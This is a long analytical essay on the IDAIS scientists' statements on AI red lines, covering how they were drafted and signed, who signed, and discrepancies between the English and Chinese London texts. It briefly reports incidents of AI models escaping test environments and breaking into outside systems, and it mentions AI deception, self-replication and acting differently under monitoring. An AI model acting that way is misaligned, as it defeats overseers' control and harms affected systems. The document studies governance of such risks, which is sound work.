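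A single trustworthy log can prove that an AI system broke a limit on its actions, but no number of clean logs can prove that it never will, especially if it behaves differently when it detects monitoring. Rival states would also have to rely on logs from each other's companies. "Verifiable" therefore describes an aim more than a current property of these limits, and achieving it depends on the research that the Venice signatories had asked for ten months earlier.

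A more practical version of red lines appeared in the same city that week. At the World AI Conference, which opened the day after the dialogue ended, the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a risk management framework that it had written with Concordia AI. It pairs red lines with early-warning indicators in seven areas:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- uncontrolled AI research by AI systems
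- deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between systems

The laboratory had co-hosted the dialogue, and two of its researchers had signed the Venice statement. But its director, Zhou Bowen, had already proposed yellow lines, a warning level below the red lines, at the 2024 conference two months before the Venice meeting, so the idea did not come only from Venice.

### London, April 2026

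The London statement, whose English and Chinese texts Tsinghua University published together, does not use the words "red line". It lists priorities for governments and developers, but not things that AI systems must never do. Its subject is also narrower. It is mainly about people who use AI to attack others, and it mentions loss of control only briefly near the end.

They argued that AI lets less skilled people carry out attacks and makes the worst attacks more damaging. They expected non-state actors with minimal capacity to gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year. As evidence, they wrote that the most advanced systems can finish in hours coding work that would take expert teams weeks, and can find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. A group that once needed years of training and a large budget to shut down a hospital or power grid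 might then need little more than access to such a system.

They expected the same development in biology, but more slowly. They wrote that in two years AI systems had gone from scoring well below experts with doctorates to outperforming them at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Controlled studies had found that AI substantially helped people write virology protocols, compared with having only the internet. The Beijing line on weapons also uses the word "substantially" but gives no such baseline. For practical laboratory work, the scientists claimed only that, as of mid-2025, AI systems could help non-experts with some of the steps. Carrying out a protocol takes different skills from writing one, so the protocol results do not show that a novice could make a virus.

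The proposal closest to the earlier statements concerns cyberattacks. Governments and developers would together set "frontier cyber capability thresholds". A model that reached one would have to be tested before release, and its release would be delayed to give defenders time to fix the weaknesses it can find. The signatories thought this especially important for open-weight models, since nobody can recall one after release.

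They wanted this written into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". A compact is a binding agreement, but the text leaves open who would sign it, which courts would enforce it and what penalty a developer would face for breaking it. Letting developers help set the thresholds is also less strict than the Oxford arrangement, under which they had to satisfy a regulator. This may be reasonable, because developers know most about what their models can do, but they also have an interest in setting the thresholds high.

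The order of events in the proposal is also odd, because reaching the threshold triggers testing, but someone has to test a model to find out whether it has reached the threshold. The Venice plan avoided this by requiring limited tests of every model and stricter ones above the threshold. The London signatories may have assumed the same, or expected an estimate based on the amount of computing used in training. They wanted the leading AI countries to build their own capacity to evaluate models, so that governments would not have to rely on developers' claims.

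In the meantime, developers would give trusted defenders early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities, and would check the identity of anyone who wanted to use the most dangerous ones. For biology, the signatories proposed levels of oversight modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, which become stricter as the organisms become more dangerous. They also wanted developers of open-weight models to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data, because safeguards added afterwards are easy to remove.

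Other measures do not depend on the model. One is compulsory screening by companies that make DNA to order, which could catch a dangerous request whether the customer had help from an AI system or a textbook. This is a useful second line of defence, and the Beijing statement contains nothing like it.

The emphasis on human attackers soon looked incomplete. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) describes a series of incidents before October 2026 in which AI models got out of poorly secured test environments and broke into outside systems, with no terrorist or lone criminal using them. In response, the signatories of an open letter that month, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked developers to keep advanced models isolated from external networks at first. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, did not sign and has argued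 that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks. Even if he is right, the identity checks and misuse monitoring prioritised in London would not have dealt with the incidents, because those measures are aimed at customers.

### From prohibitions to triggers

The Beijing signatories wanted certain AI systems never to be built, while those in London, two years later, wanted the release of a certain kind of system delayed, with trusted users getting access first. The five statements compare as follows.

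| Statement | What calls for a response | The response |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | A system crosses a red line that governments have still to define | Immediate shut-down of every copy |
| Beijing | A system would cross one of five red lines | Nobody may develop or deploy it |
| Venice | A model reaches an early-warning threshold | A safety case, and perhaps no further training or release until experts approve |
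| Shanghai | A system takes an action that AI must never take | The action is off limits everywhere, and an international body coordinates verification |
| London | A model reaches a cyber capability threshold | Testing before release, and a delay |

The drift is uneven. The Oxford statement already included a trigger, registration above a certain level of capability, and the Shanghai signatories went back to "never" after the Venice group had focused mostly on thresholds. Much of the evidence for a drift therefore comes from the London statement.

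One explanation is that the method matured. The Beijing signatories had said that researchers needed to operationalise the red lines, and a threshold is a step towards that. The Venice text supports this reading well, because its thresholds are warnings about red lines that still apply, and developers must still show that their systems will not cross them. Even the London statement offers some support, since a legal compact would bind developers more tightly than their voluntary promises, and a government could order a delay to a single release within a month.

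The other explanation is that the scientists retreated, and the Venice statement also contains some evidence for this. Six months after reaching a consensus on red lines, the signatories wrote that "further scientific consensus on risks and red lines" was still necessary. They also replaced the Beijing minimum of a third of research budgets for safety with funds worth "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research.

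The London text is much stronger evidence. It sets thresholds with no red line above them, so it rules out no level of capability entirely. Delays are "not necessarily permanent". The signatories accepted that "some damage is now likely" and hoped to keep it below the scale of a whole society. In biology, they would let vetted researchers use dangerous capabilities until defences improve, whereas the Beijing red line on weapons had no exceptions.

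The change of subject partly explains this. Security testers need the same skills as attackers, so a complete ban would also hinder defenders. Nobody has a similar use for a system that deceives its makers. A ban would also have come too late, because by April 2026 the signatories believed that AI systems could already break into every major browser.

The Venice statement seems to refine the dialogues' method, while the London statement seems to retreat from red lines, at least on cyberattacks. That retreat was probably reasonable if the signatories were right about what AI systems could already do. A later statement on loss of control that also left out red lines would be more worrying, because the argument that AI is useful for defence would not apply there.

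## How is a statement drafted, agreed and signed?

The Safe AI Forum does not appear to have published minutes of the IDAIS meetings or any rules for drafting the statements. The press releases and signatory lists show the order of events fairly well, but they don't cover how participants argued over the wording.

### From the invitation to publication

The organisers first choose whom to invite. They have not explained how, but Guest and colleagues, including the forum's Fynn Heide, recommended in a 2023 guide inviting people who want to solve the problem, will follow the meeting's norms, can look beyond official positions and have good connections to the groups the meeting hopes to influence. Such people would probably agree on a good deal before drafting began, since a scientist who thought the risks were imaginary would be unlikely to be invited.

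Many participants sign more than one statement. IDAIS's published lists show that 11 of the 24 people who signed in Beijing had already signed at Oxford, and 21 of the 32 who signed in Shanghai had signed at least one earlier statement. This probably speeds up drafting, because someone who signed the Beijing red lines can hardly object when the Venice statement refers to them.

The meetings open with talks. In Beijing, scientists spent the first day presenting research agendas and discussing possible regulation. The discussion ended in a consensus statement, which they presented to officials the next day. In Venice, according to IDAIS, the scientists based their statement on the first day's sessions and presented it to policymakers on the second. The London meeting lasted three days, so its participants may have had longer to prepare theirs.

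A day is little time to agree a statement. If each of the 24 Beijing signatories had commented on the text for ten minutes, the comments alone would have taken four hours, on top of the talks. Someone probably arrived with a draft, or a few people wrote one while the others talked. Guest and colleagues suggested small working groups for questions that the whole group can't settle, partly because organisers can pick members who will find it easy to talk to each other. The organisers' accounts of IDAIS don't mention any such groups.

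The participants and organisers then sign by name. Heide signed each of the first four statements, and three of his colleagues at the forum also signed in Venice. Guest and colleagues would probably not object. They cite a handbook on unofficial diplomacy whose author wants facilitators to be impartial, meaning that they treat everyone fairly, but not necessarily neutral. Guest and colleagues also want facilitators to be open about their motives, and organisers who sign make their support for the text public. But signing also gives the people running the sessions a stake in the text.

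Signatories don't have to attend the whole meeting. Mary Robinson, a former President of Ireland, signed the Venice statement but joined the meeting only on the second day, with the policymakers to whom the scientists presented the statement. Geoffrey Hinton joined the Venice signatories remotely, according to a photo caption in Tobin's article, which Portside republished. A signature therefore shows that someone accepted the text, but not that they helped write it.

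The scientists usually show the statement to powerful people before the public sees it. In Beijing, the audience included officials and chief executives such as Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* records that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but the organisers wrote that account and had reason to stress a warm welcome. The Shanghai group also showed its statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives.

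The statement is then published in English and Chinese, often about a week after the meeting. The organisers' release on the Beijing meeting came out six days after it ended, and the IDAIS release on Venice after eight. The Oxford meeting ran from 18 to 20 October 2023, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, and CHAI published its release 11 days later. For London, Tsinghua University posted both language versions on 27 May 2026, 38 days after the meeting, though they may have appeared elsewhere first.

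These gaps leave time to change a statement. For example, officials in Beijing could have asked for a softer phrase on 11 March, and the group could have added it before the release on 17 March. Nothing suggests that this happened, but no dated draft has been published that would rule it out.

### What the organisers have not disclosed

Four parts of the procedure are not public:

- who writes the first draft, and who decides between competing wordings
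- whether participants see a draft before they arrive
- what the group considered and struck out
- who attended but did not sign

In their 2023 guide, Guest and colleagues listed measures that a dialogue might usefully discuss, including licences for the largest training runs, safety tests before release, tracking of large computing clusters and better monitoring of AI incidents. The Oxford statement contains similar proposals for all four, which suggests the organisers came with ideas about content as well as about seating and translation. This is weak evidence that they wrote the first draft, because these proposals were common in AI governance at the time and the participants could easily have brought them along. Guest and colleagues also advise organisers who present such ideas to let participants shape the result.

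The organisers' accounts name two people who attended without signing. IDAIS lists Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, among the prominent attendees in Shanghai, but he is not on the list of signatories, although two of his researchers are. Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the four founders, is not on the Venice list of signatories. Gardels printed a photograph of him at the venue, and Zhang praised the dialogues in the organisers' release, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*.

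Neither absence proves disagreement. The web page may omit a signatory by mistake, which seems the more likely explanation for Zhang, since he signed in Beijing before Venice and in Shanghai after it. Zhou may have had reasons for not signing that related to his position. The release on Venice mentions "former heads of state", but Robinson is the only one on the list, so at least one more may have attended without signing.

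There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Guest and colleagues recommended the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but not reveal who said it, because people speak more freely when their remarks won't be attributed to them. They also suggested publishing only some of the participants' names, to lower the political risk of attending. IDAIS does something close to this, naming everyone who signs and only some of those who don't.

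Guest and colleagues also describe a more open model. In 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety guidelines for recombinant DNA, an early form of genetic engineering, and let journalists in. Paul Berg, the main organiser, thought the journalists' presence made the recommendations more legitimate, since nobody could dismiss them as the work of a secretive group. Guest and colleagues thought this benefit generally mattered less than free discussion, except where a dialogue especially needs wide legitimacy. Red lines for AI are arguably such a case, because the scientists want whole countries to accept them.

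The organisers could disclose more without breaking anyone's confidence. They could publish an unattributed list of the red lines that the Beijing group discussed and dropped. Outsiders could then tell whether, say, a ban on AI systems that kill people was left out because of disagreement or lack of time.

### The two versions of the London statement

The London statement is the best place to look for traces of the drafting, because its English and Chinese versions differ. Tsinghua University labels the English version the original and the Chinese version the official translation.

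| English original | Chinese translation, put back into English | Effect of the Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| States should "commit to prevention efforts" | States should commit to working together to prevent these threats | Asks for joint action |
| "some frontier AI systems" can carry out attacks that took specialists weeks | Frontier AI systems can do so | Broader |
| "Some damage is now likely" | Some damage is now hard to avoid | More certain |
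| Significant damage "is likely in the coming year" | Cyberattacks may cause major damage within the year | Less certain |
| "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake | Hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives | Less money, more lives |
| Non-state actors include "individuals, criminal groups, and other non-governmental entities" | Non-state actors are those acting without government authorisation | A different test |

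In the Chinese version, the money figure is ten times too low and the number of deaths is ten times too high. This seems most likely to be a translator's mistake. Chinese counts large numbers in units of ten thousand and a hundred million, so a translator has to regroup the zeros and can easily lose or gain one. It is also hard to see why anyone would introduce these errors deliberately.

The footnote on non-state actors matters more for policy. Suppose a government orders a private company to break into a foreign hospital's network. The company counts as a non-state actor under the English footnote, because it is a non-governmental entity that intends to misuse AI, but not under the Chinese one, because its government authorised the attack. The whole statement asks states to act against attacks by non-state actors, so two governments reading different language versions could disagree about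 whether it covers hired hackers.

The Chinese footnote is also unlikely to be a translation of the English one, because it mentions ideology and economic gain as possible motives, while the English footnote doesn't mention motives. More likely, the translator worked from an earlier draft and nobody updated the Chinese when the English changed. The layout also suggests that no one checked the two versions side by side. The English text lists faster work on defences against biological attacks as a separate priority, but the Chinese text on Tsinghua's page runs it into the item on screening DNA orders.

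The differences don't follow any political pattern. The Chinese version is firmer about damage in one place and weaker in another. Its added promise to work together is the change most likely to please a government, but elsewhere the English version also calls for coordinated action and says the United States and China have a particular responsibility for it.

So the group seems to have agreed its wording in English, at least for London, and whoever finished the English text settled the final wording of what the signatories had agreed. Someone else, whose name is not public, decided what most Chinese readers would see. The Chinese scientists did not necessarily have less say than the others, because many AI researchers in China work comfortably in English. Treaties in two languages often state which version prevails if they conflict. The London statement has no such clause, only Tsinghua's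 labels. The one sentence that every government might quote, about what is at stake, gives different numbers in English and Chinese.

### How three other groups handle objections

Scientists also write other kinds of joint text. The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence on AI risks for governments. The Singapore Consensus sets priorities for safety research. The US-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy issues policy recommendations to both governments.

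| Text | Who drafts it | Who may object | What happens to an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS statements | Participants jointly, with no lead writer named | Anyone asked to sign | Not public, though an objector can refuse to sign |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair and a writing group | An expert panel nominated by governments and international bodies | The chair decides, and the report can note the dissent |
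| Singapore Consensus (2026) | Three lead writers and four other coordinators, under a steering committee | Presumably any contributor | No stated rule |
| US-China Track II agreement | Not stated | Presumably either delegation | No stated rule, but the text attributes some views to one side |

Only the International AI Safety Report has a clear rule for disagreement. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and TechRound's *Global experts unite first international AI safety report* describes him as having ultimate responsibility, with the panel as advisers. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated a panel member (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Outside organisations also comment, and the 2026 edition acknowledges RAND, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Carnegie Endowment among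 its reviewers.

Suppose a panel member thinks a draft overstates the evidence that AI systems can copy themselves. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety principles and procedures*, a secretariat collects the panel's comments and Bengio looks for wording that everyone can accept. If he can't find any, he decides. According to a summary of the rules in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the panel then receives a near-final version, and if the member still disagrees, the report can note the dissenting view.

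At an IDAIS meeting, a participant who objected to the draft wording could argue for something weaker, give in, or refuse to sign. Readers of the statement would not learn about the first two, and would notice a refusal only if they knew the person had attended.

Under the IDAIS method, no scientist has to sign a sentence that a chair has imposed. A short text without dissenting footnotes is also a clearer signal to rival governments than a long report. But outsiders can't tell whether 24 people all strongly supported a red line or whether ten of them barely tolerated it, and the need to satisfy every signatory tends to loosen the wording.

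*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore Conference on AI, 2025) is more open about its writers. Its first edition came out of a conference in April 2025 and aims to identify research areas that are "broadly agreed to be valuable", which is a lower bar than every signatory accepting every line.

The second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), lists Casper, Mindermann and Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI as lead writers. Its 14-member steering committee included all four IDAIS founders. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed in their individual capacities, and the text came out in July, two months after the meeting. The account of who took part includes no procedure for contributors who object to a passage.

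That may matter less for a research agenda than for a list of prohibitions. If a contributor thinks the agenda neglects a topic, such as tests for systems that behave differently when watched, the writers can add it without removing anything others want. But if a participant in Beijing had thought the line on cyberattacks would stop legitimate security testing, the group would have had to change that line or lose the signature.

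The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of an off-the-record meeting in Beijing on 28–31 October 2025. It lists 16 Chinese and 8 American delegates, each group with a named leader. They reviewed trade, chips and wireless networks as well as AI, and recommended that both countries promote initiatives on AI safety red lines. The document does not identify its drafters, and it has a list of delegates instead of the signatories found on an IDAIS statement.

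Most of its findings begin with some form of "both sides agreed", but the drafters could keep a disputed point in the text by attributing it to one side. For example, they wrote that Chinese participants had characterised China's export controls on rare earths as a response to American restrictions on chips. The American delegates could accept that sentence without accepting the claim. An IDAIS group could not easily do the same, because its members sign as individuals and are not divided into sides.

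The delegates also noted that the Chinese word 安全 can mean both safety and security, and that it does not match what Americans mean by "AI security". The Chinese version of the London statement uses that word, without comment, for the safety research it says governments should fund, so an official in Beijing could read the statement as a call for security research.

As with the IDAIS releases, the date on the US-China agreement is not the date of its last edit. The agreement is dated October 2025 but mentions a TikTok deal that the two governments reached after the dialogue. Someone therefore added to the text after the dialogue ended, and it is unclear from the text whether the delegates approved the additions.

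Organisers can avoid all this by not seeking a consensus. When Concordia AI and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation held a closed workshop on AI testing in December 2024, Concordia AI (2024) published a summary of "some common views" and warned readers not to assume that the participants endorsed all of it. Participants therefore had no need to object to anything, but a government could hardly cite the summary as the view of the 20 or so people present, because none of them had agreed to it.

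Voting is another option. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which co-hosted the London meeting, had proposed it a year earlier for a scientific panel on AI at the United Nations. Its *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) would let the panel's advisory council change a report's wording by a two-thirds majority on each amendment. The council would try to approve the final text by consensus but could fall back on the same majority, and the proposal allows notes of dissent. With 30 members, 20 could pass a firm red line over the objections of the other ten. IDAIS would probably lose some signatures if it adopted this rule, and a red line that most of the Chinese participants had voted against would be of little use.

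A smaller change would suit the dialogues better. Guest and colleagues suggested that a public summary could identify topics on which participants were still uncertain or had not reached consensus. The Venice signatories went a little way towards this by calling for further consensus, but they did not specify which risks or red lines they meant, which they could have done in one more paragraph without naming anyone.

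## Whose consensus is it?

The organisers decide who comes to an IDAIS meeting, so agreement among the signatories partly reflects who was invited. The weight the Beijing red lines deserve as expert opinion depends on who signed them and on whether researchers who weren't there agree.

### The Beijing signatories

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 24 people who signed in Beijing. The table counts them by main post and by the country of their institution in March 2024.

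| Main post | China | US | Canada | UK | Singapore | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| State-linked body, or former official | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Company | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Organiser | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 13 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 24 |

The state-linked bodies are the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, and the government-backed Beijing Academy of AI, which co-hosted the meeting and supplied three signatories. The former official is Fu Ying, who was a Chinese vice foreign minister. The division is rough, since Tsinghua and Peking University also belong to the state. FAR.AI's page on the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* also tags Conor McGurk of the Safe AI Forum as a Beijing signatory, which would bring the total to 25.

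More than half of the signatories worked in China. All four company signatories were Chinese, while everyone from North America and Britain was an academic or an organiser.

No head of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or any other leading American laboratory signed any of the first four statements, although Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed in Venice and Shanghai. There is no public record of whether the organisers invited the heads of those three companies. Leaders from all three have acknowledged the danger elsewhere. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 sentence on extinction. That sentence required nothing specific of their companies, while the Beijing statement would have made them prove that their models stay within the red lines.

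Most countries were also unrepresented, with no signatory working for an institution in the European Union, India, Japan, Africa or Latin America. The organisers could reply that an agreement among the few countries that build the most advanced systems would prevent most of the danger. But the signatories also wanted to close global markets to countries whose regulations fail an international audit. A Brazilian company could then lose its foreign customers because Brazil's rules didn't match red lines agreed without anyone from a Brazilian institution.

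### Selection by invitation

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies existential risk, signed the Beijing statement and said afterwards that there had been "remarkable agreement" on AI safety and the red lines, Silicon UK reported. This could mean that experts from rival countries found they saw the same dangers, though a sceptic would say the organisers had invited people who were already worried.

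Some arithmetic supports the sceptic. If half of all AI researchers put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, and the organisers had picked 24 researchers at random, the chance that all 24 would come from that half would be 0.5 to the power of 24, or about one in 17 million. Someone who put the risk at 1 per cent might still sign, so the real odds are not as extreme, but a random group would still be very unlikely to agree this completely.

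*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an idea of how strong selection can be. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5 per cent on average. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave an average of 16.2 per cent, and the medians were further apart, at about 50 and 5 per cent. The surveys covered different populations, and slightly different wording and the two years between them may explain part of the gap. But people who choose to attend an event on AI risk are probably more worried about it than those who don't, and the same is likely true of people who travel to Beijing to discuss it.

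How the participants were chosen explains their agreement that AI is dangerous better than it explains their agreement on the list of red lines. A Chinese or American scientist could be very worried about AI and still want their own country to be free to build systems for cyberattacks, but the Beijing group ruled out such systems for everyone.

### What other AI researchers think

A survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run four times since 2016 is a better guide to the wider field. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest round, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 responses remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

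The median respondent saw a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

Concern therefore extends far beyond the IDAIS signatories, but nine in ten of the invited researchers did not answer. Commenting on an earlier round, a reader of AI Impacts' post on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the survey. In the worst case, everyone who didn't respond would have given less than 10 per cent, and the roughly 760 people who gave at least that much would make up only 4 per cent of those invited. The true share is probably much higher. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues checked the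 2023 round for this bias by comparing how readily different groups responded, but this can't directly show the views of those who didn't respond.

AI Impacts also thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. These researchers may be no less worried about AI. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI systems with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

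The survey results that Portfolio reports suggest that some of the Beijing lines would have more support than others, although the results do not cover red lines. Around 70 per cent of respondents saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in dangerous groups obtaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses, which is close to the subject of the weapons line. Only 46 per cent felt the same about a powerful AI system with badly set goals, the danger behind the lines on power seeking and deception.

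Worry about AI also does not necessarily lead to support for restrictions. When asked what pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent of the researchers chose a faster one, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one. But 72 per cent wanted more safety research. The Beijing signatories' demand for more safety funding therefore probably represents the field better than their demand that nobody build certain systems.

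A smaller survey is relevant to the red line on self-improvement. In October 2026 the website Cybernews questioned 103 researchers, and 64 per cent found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. With so few respondents, the figure is only a rough indication.

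### Scientists who reject the premise

Yann LeCun is the best-known dissenter. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate of the chance of catastrophe as below 0.01 per cent, against 10 to 20 per cent for Hinton and 20 per cent for Bengio. The list comes from secondary sources, and the people on it may have had different outcomes in mind. But different definitions are unlikely to explain a gap of at least a thousandfold.

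LeCun has long argued that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, so a very capable machine would not try to take control unless people built it to. If he is right, the red lines on replication, power seeking and deception are much less urgent. The lines on weapons and cyberattacks would still matter, because people could deliberately use AI to do harm.

One possible reply is that the doubters don't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, have had little exposure to the main concepts of AI safety. This lack of exposure may explain some of the indifference in the field, but not LeCun's doubts, since he has debated these questions in public for years. The finding also doesn't show that knowing the concepts makes people worry, since people who already worry are more likely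 to study them.

Other critics object to the quality of the claims. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, argued in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be open to disproof, "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". Khlaaf was responding to predictions of human extinction, but the point also applies to the opening of the Beijing statement, where the signatories wrote that AI "may pose catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". Nothing that happens in the next few years could prove that false. The red lines are less open to this objection, because evaluators can at least try to find out whether a particular system can copy itself.

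Scripps News also spoke to Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science. He doubted that an AI system could make a working virus, because temperature, sequence and order all have to be right, and "if one piece is out of the place, the whole thing collapses". His argument counts against the idea that AI could easily wipe out humanity with a virus, but less against the red line on weapons, which is about helping people who may already have a laboratory. A state programme might need only the part of the work that an AI system can do.

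### Harms that are already happening

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors made a different objection in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in training the largest AI models. They argued that attention to hypothetical future dangers distracts from harms that AI companies already cause, such as the exploitation of workers and the spread of synthetic media. The same criticism applies to IDAIS, since none of the Beijing red lines covers either.

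Researchers' stated priorities give the critics some support. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent of respondents saw substantial or extreme cause for concern about AI making false information easier to spread, far more than for any loss-of-control scenario. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. Both findings are compatible with the high estimates of the chance of catastrophe, because someone can take a remote danger seriously and still worry more about a common one.

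Another panel of experts might have chosen different red lines. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. For 18 of them, they saw at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm within five years if current trends continue. The bar for "catastrophic" was fairly low, since a loss of more than 100 billion dollars was enough even if nobody died. Assuming that people take practical countermeasures, five kinds of risk stayed above 10 per cent:

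- dangerous capabilities
- weapons and cyberattacks
- environmental harm
- inequality and unemployment
- centralisation of power

The Beijing lines deal with the first two and largely leave out the rest. Leaving out unemployment makes sense because it results from many people making lawful decisions, so no single AI system crosses a line by causing it. That reasoning doesn't apply to all present harms. Governments could forbid AI systems from carrying out mass surveillance, for instance, but the Beijing group might have found that much harder to agree on.

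### Do the Chinese signatories speak for themselves?

Some people doubt that Chinese scientists can speak independently of their government, and others doubt that their signatures indicate what the government will do. These doubts are in tension. If a scientist in Beijing needs permission to sign, the signature at least suggests that officials had no strong objection; if not, the scientist is speaking independently. The signature is least informative in the intermediate case, where officials would block a text that threatened their plans but allow this one because it commits them to nothing.

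The evidence is mixed. Chinese officials attended the Beijing meeting, and the Financial Times' *Chinese and western scientists identify ‘red lines’ on AI risks* took this as a sign of "tacit official endorsement". Two of the later Shanghai signatories worked at a research academy under China's industry ministry. But Zhang Hongjiang and Ya-Qin Zhang publicly backed lower minimums for safety spending than the one they had signed, which would be odd if the signatories were all following instructions.

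Officials' own words are better evidence of state policy than scientists' signatures. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), draws on several statements by officials, including Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang's speech at Davos in January 2025 and remarks by China's ambassador to the United Nations Security Council. MIRI wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, so it has a reason to look for encouraging signs.

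Even so, agreement between rivals is more informative than agreement among friends. If only Americans had signed, a Chinese official could suspect a plan to hold China back, and an American official could have the same worry about a list signed only by Chinese scientists. Those suspicions are less plausible when both groups sign.

How much a signature shows about someone's concern depends on what the signatory stood to lose. In March 2024 the best American models were ahead of the Chinese ones, so limits on the most advanced systems would have affected American companies first. The Chinese executives therefore gave up little by signing. The head of OpenAI would have given up more, so that signature would have been better evidence that the concern outweighs self-interest.

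The scientists on both sides also share an interest, because several of them do safety research and the statement asks for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to it. The organisers are less open to the charge that AI companies are funding the warnings because, according to FAR.AI's page, the Safe AI Forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories.

### What scientists can certify

Even if the signatories were a perfect sample of the world's AI researchers, their agreement would carry more authority on some sentences of the Beijing statement than on others. Scientists can test whether an AI system can copy itself, how often it succeeds and which safeguards stop it. But saying that "No AI system should be able to" copy itself is a judgement about what people ought to accept, and computer scientists have no special authority on that.

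For example, experts might agree that releasing a model would double the very small chance of someone making a dangerous virus, and would also bring a new vaccine forward by a year. Further experiments could not settle whether to release it, because that depends on how much danger people will accept for the benefit and on who would bear the danger.

Some people close to the dialogues have recognised this. Bengio called for "both scientific and political solutions" after the Beijing meeting, according to DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* (2024). Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI and signed the Shanghai statement, described red lines as "risks that may be intolerable to the international community". He argued for them from the precautionary principle, which recommends acting against a grave danger before its likelihood is certain. Evidence alone cannot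 establish that principle, because it is about how to decide.

Uncertainty about the odds makes the value judgement more important. In September 2026 Hinton said that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable, but that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. If the experts can't supply a reliable number, a government has to decide how cautious to be without one. The signatories can tell it what the systems do and what they fear might follow, but they have no better claim to decide whether to refuse the risk than the people who would live with it.

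## Why are the red lines worded so loosely?

IDAIS participants sign by name, and any of them can refuse. Looser wording gives them less to object to. If the group wants everyone to sign, it can keep a precise clause only if nobody would refuse to sign because of it.

### The arithmetic of unanimity

As a hypothetical example, suppose 24 people, the number who signed in Beijing, consider a precise clause, such as a ban on AI systems that can carry out a cyberattack costing more than 10 million dollars. Each has a 95 per cent chance of accepting it, independently of the others. The chance that all 24 accept is 0.95 to the power of 24, or about 29 per cent, so a clause that needs unanimous support would usually fail even when almost everyone supports it.

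If each person accepts a clause with a probability of 0.99, the chance that all 24 accept it rises to about 79 per cent. But the Beijing statement has five red lines, which require 120 acceptances, and the chance of getting them all is only about 30 per cent. For the whole list to have a 90 per cent chance of acceptance, each person would have to object to fewer than one clause in a thousand.

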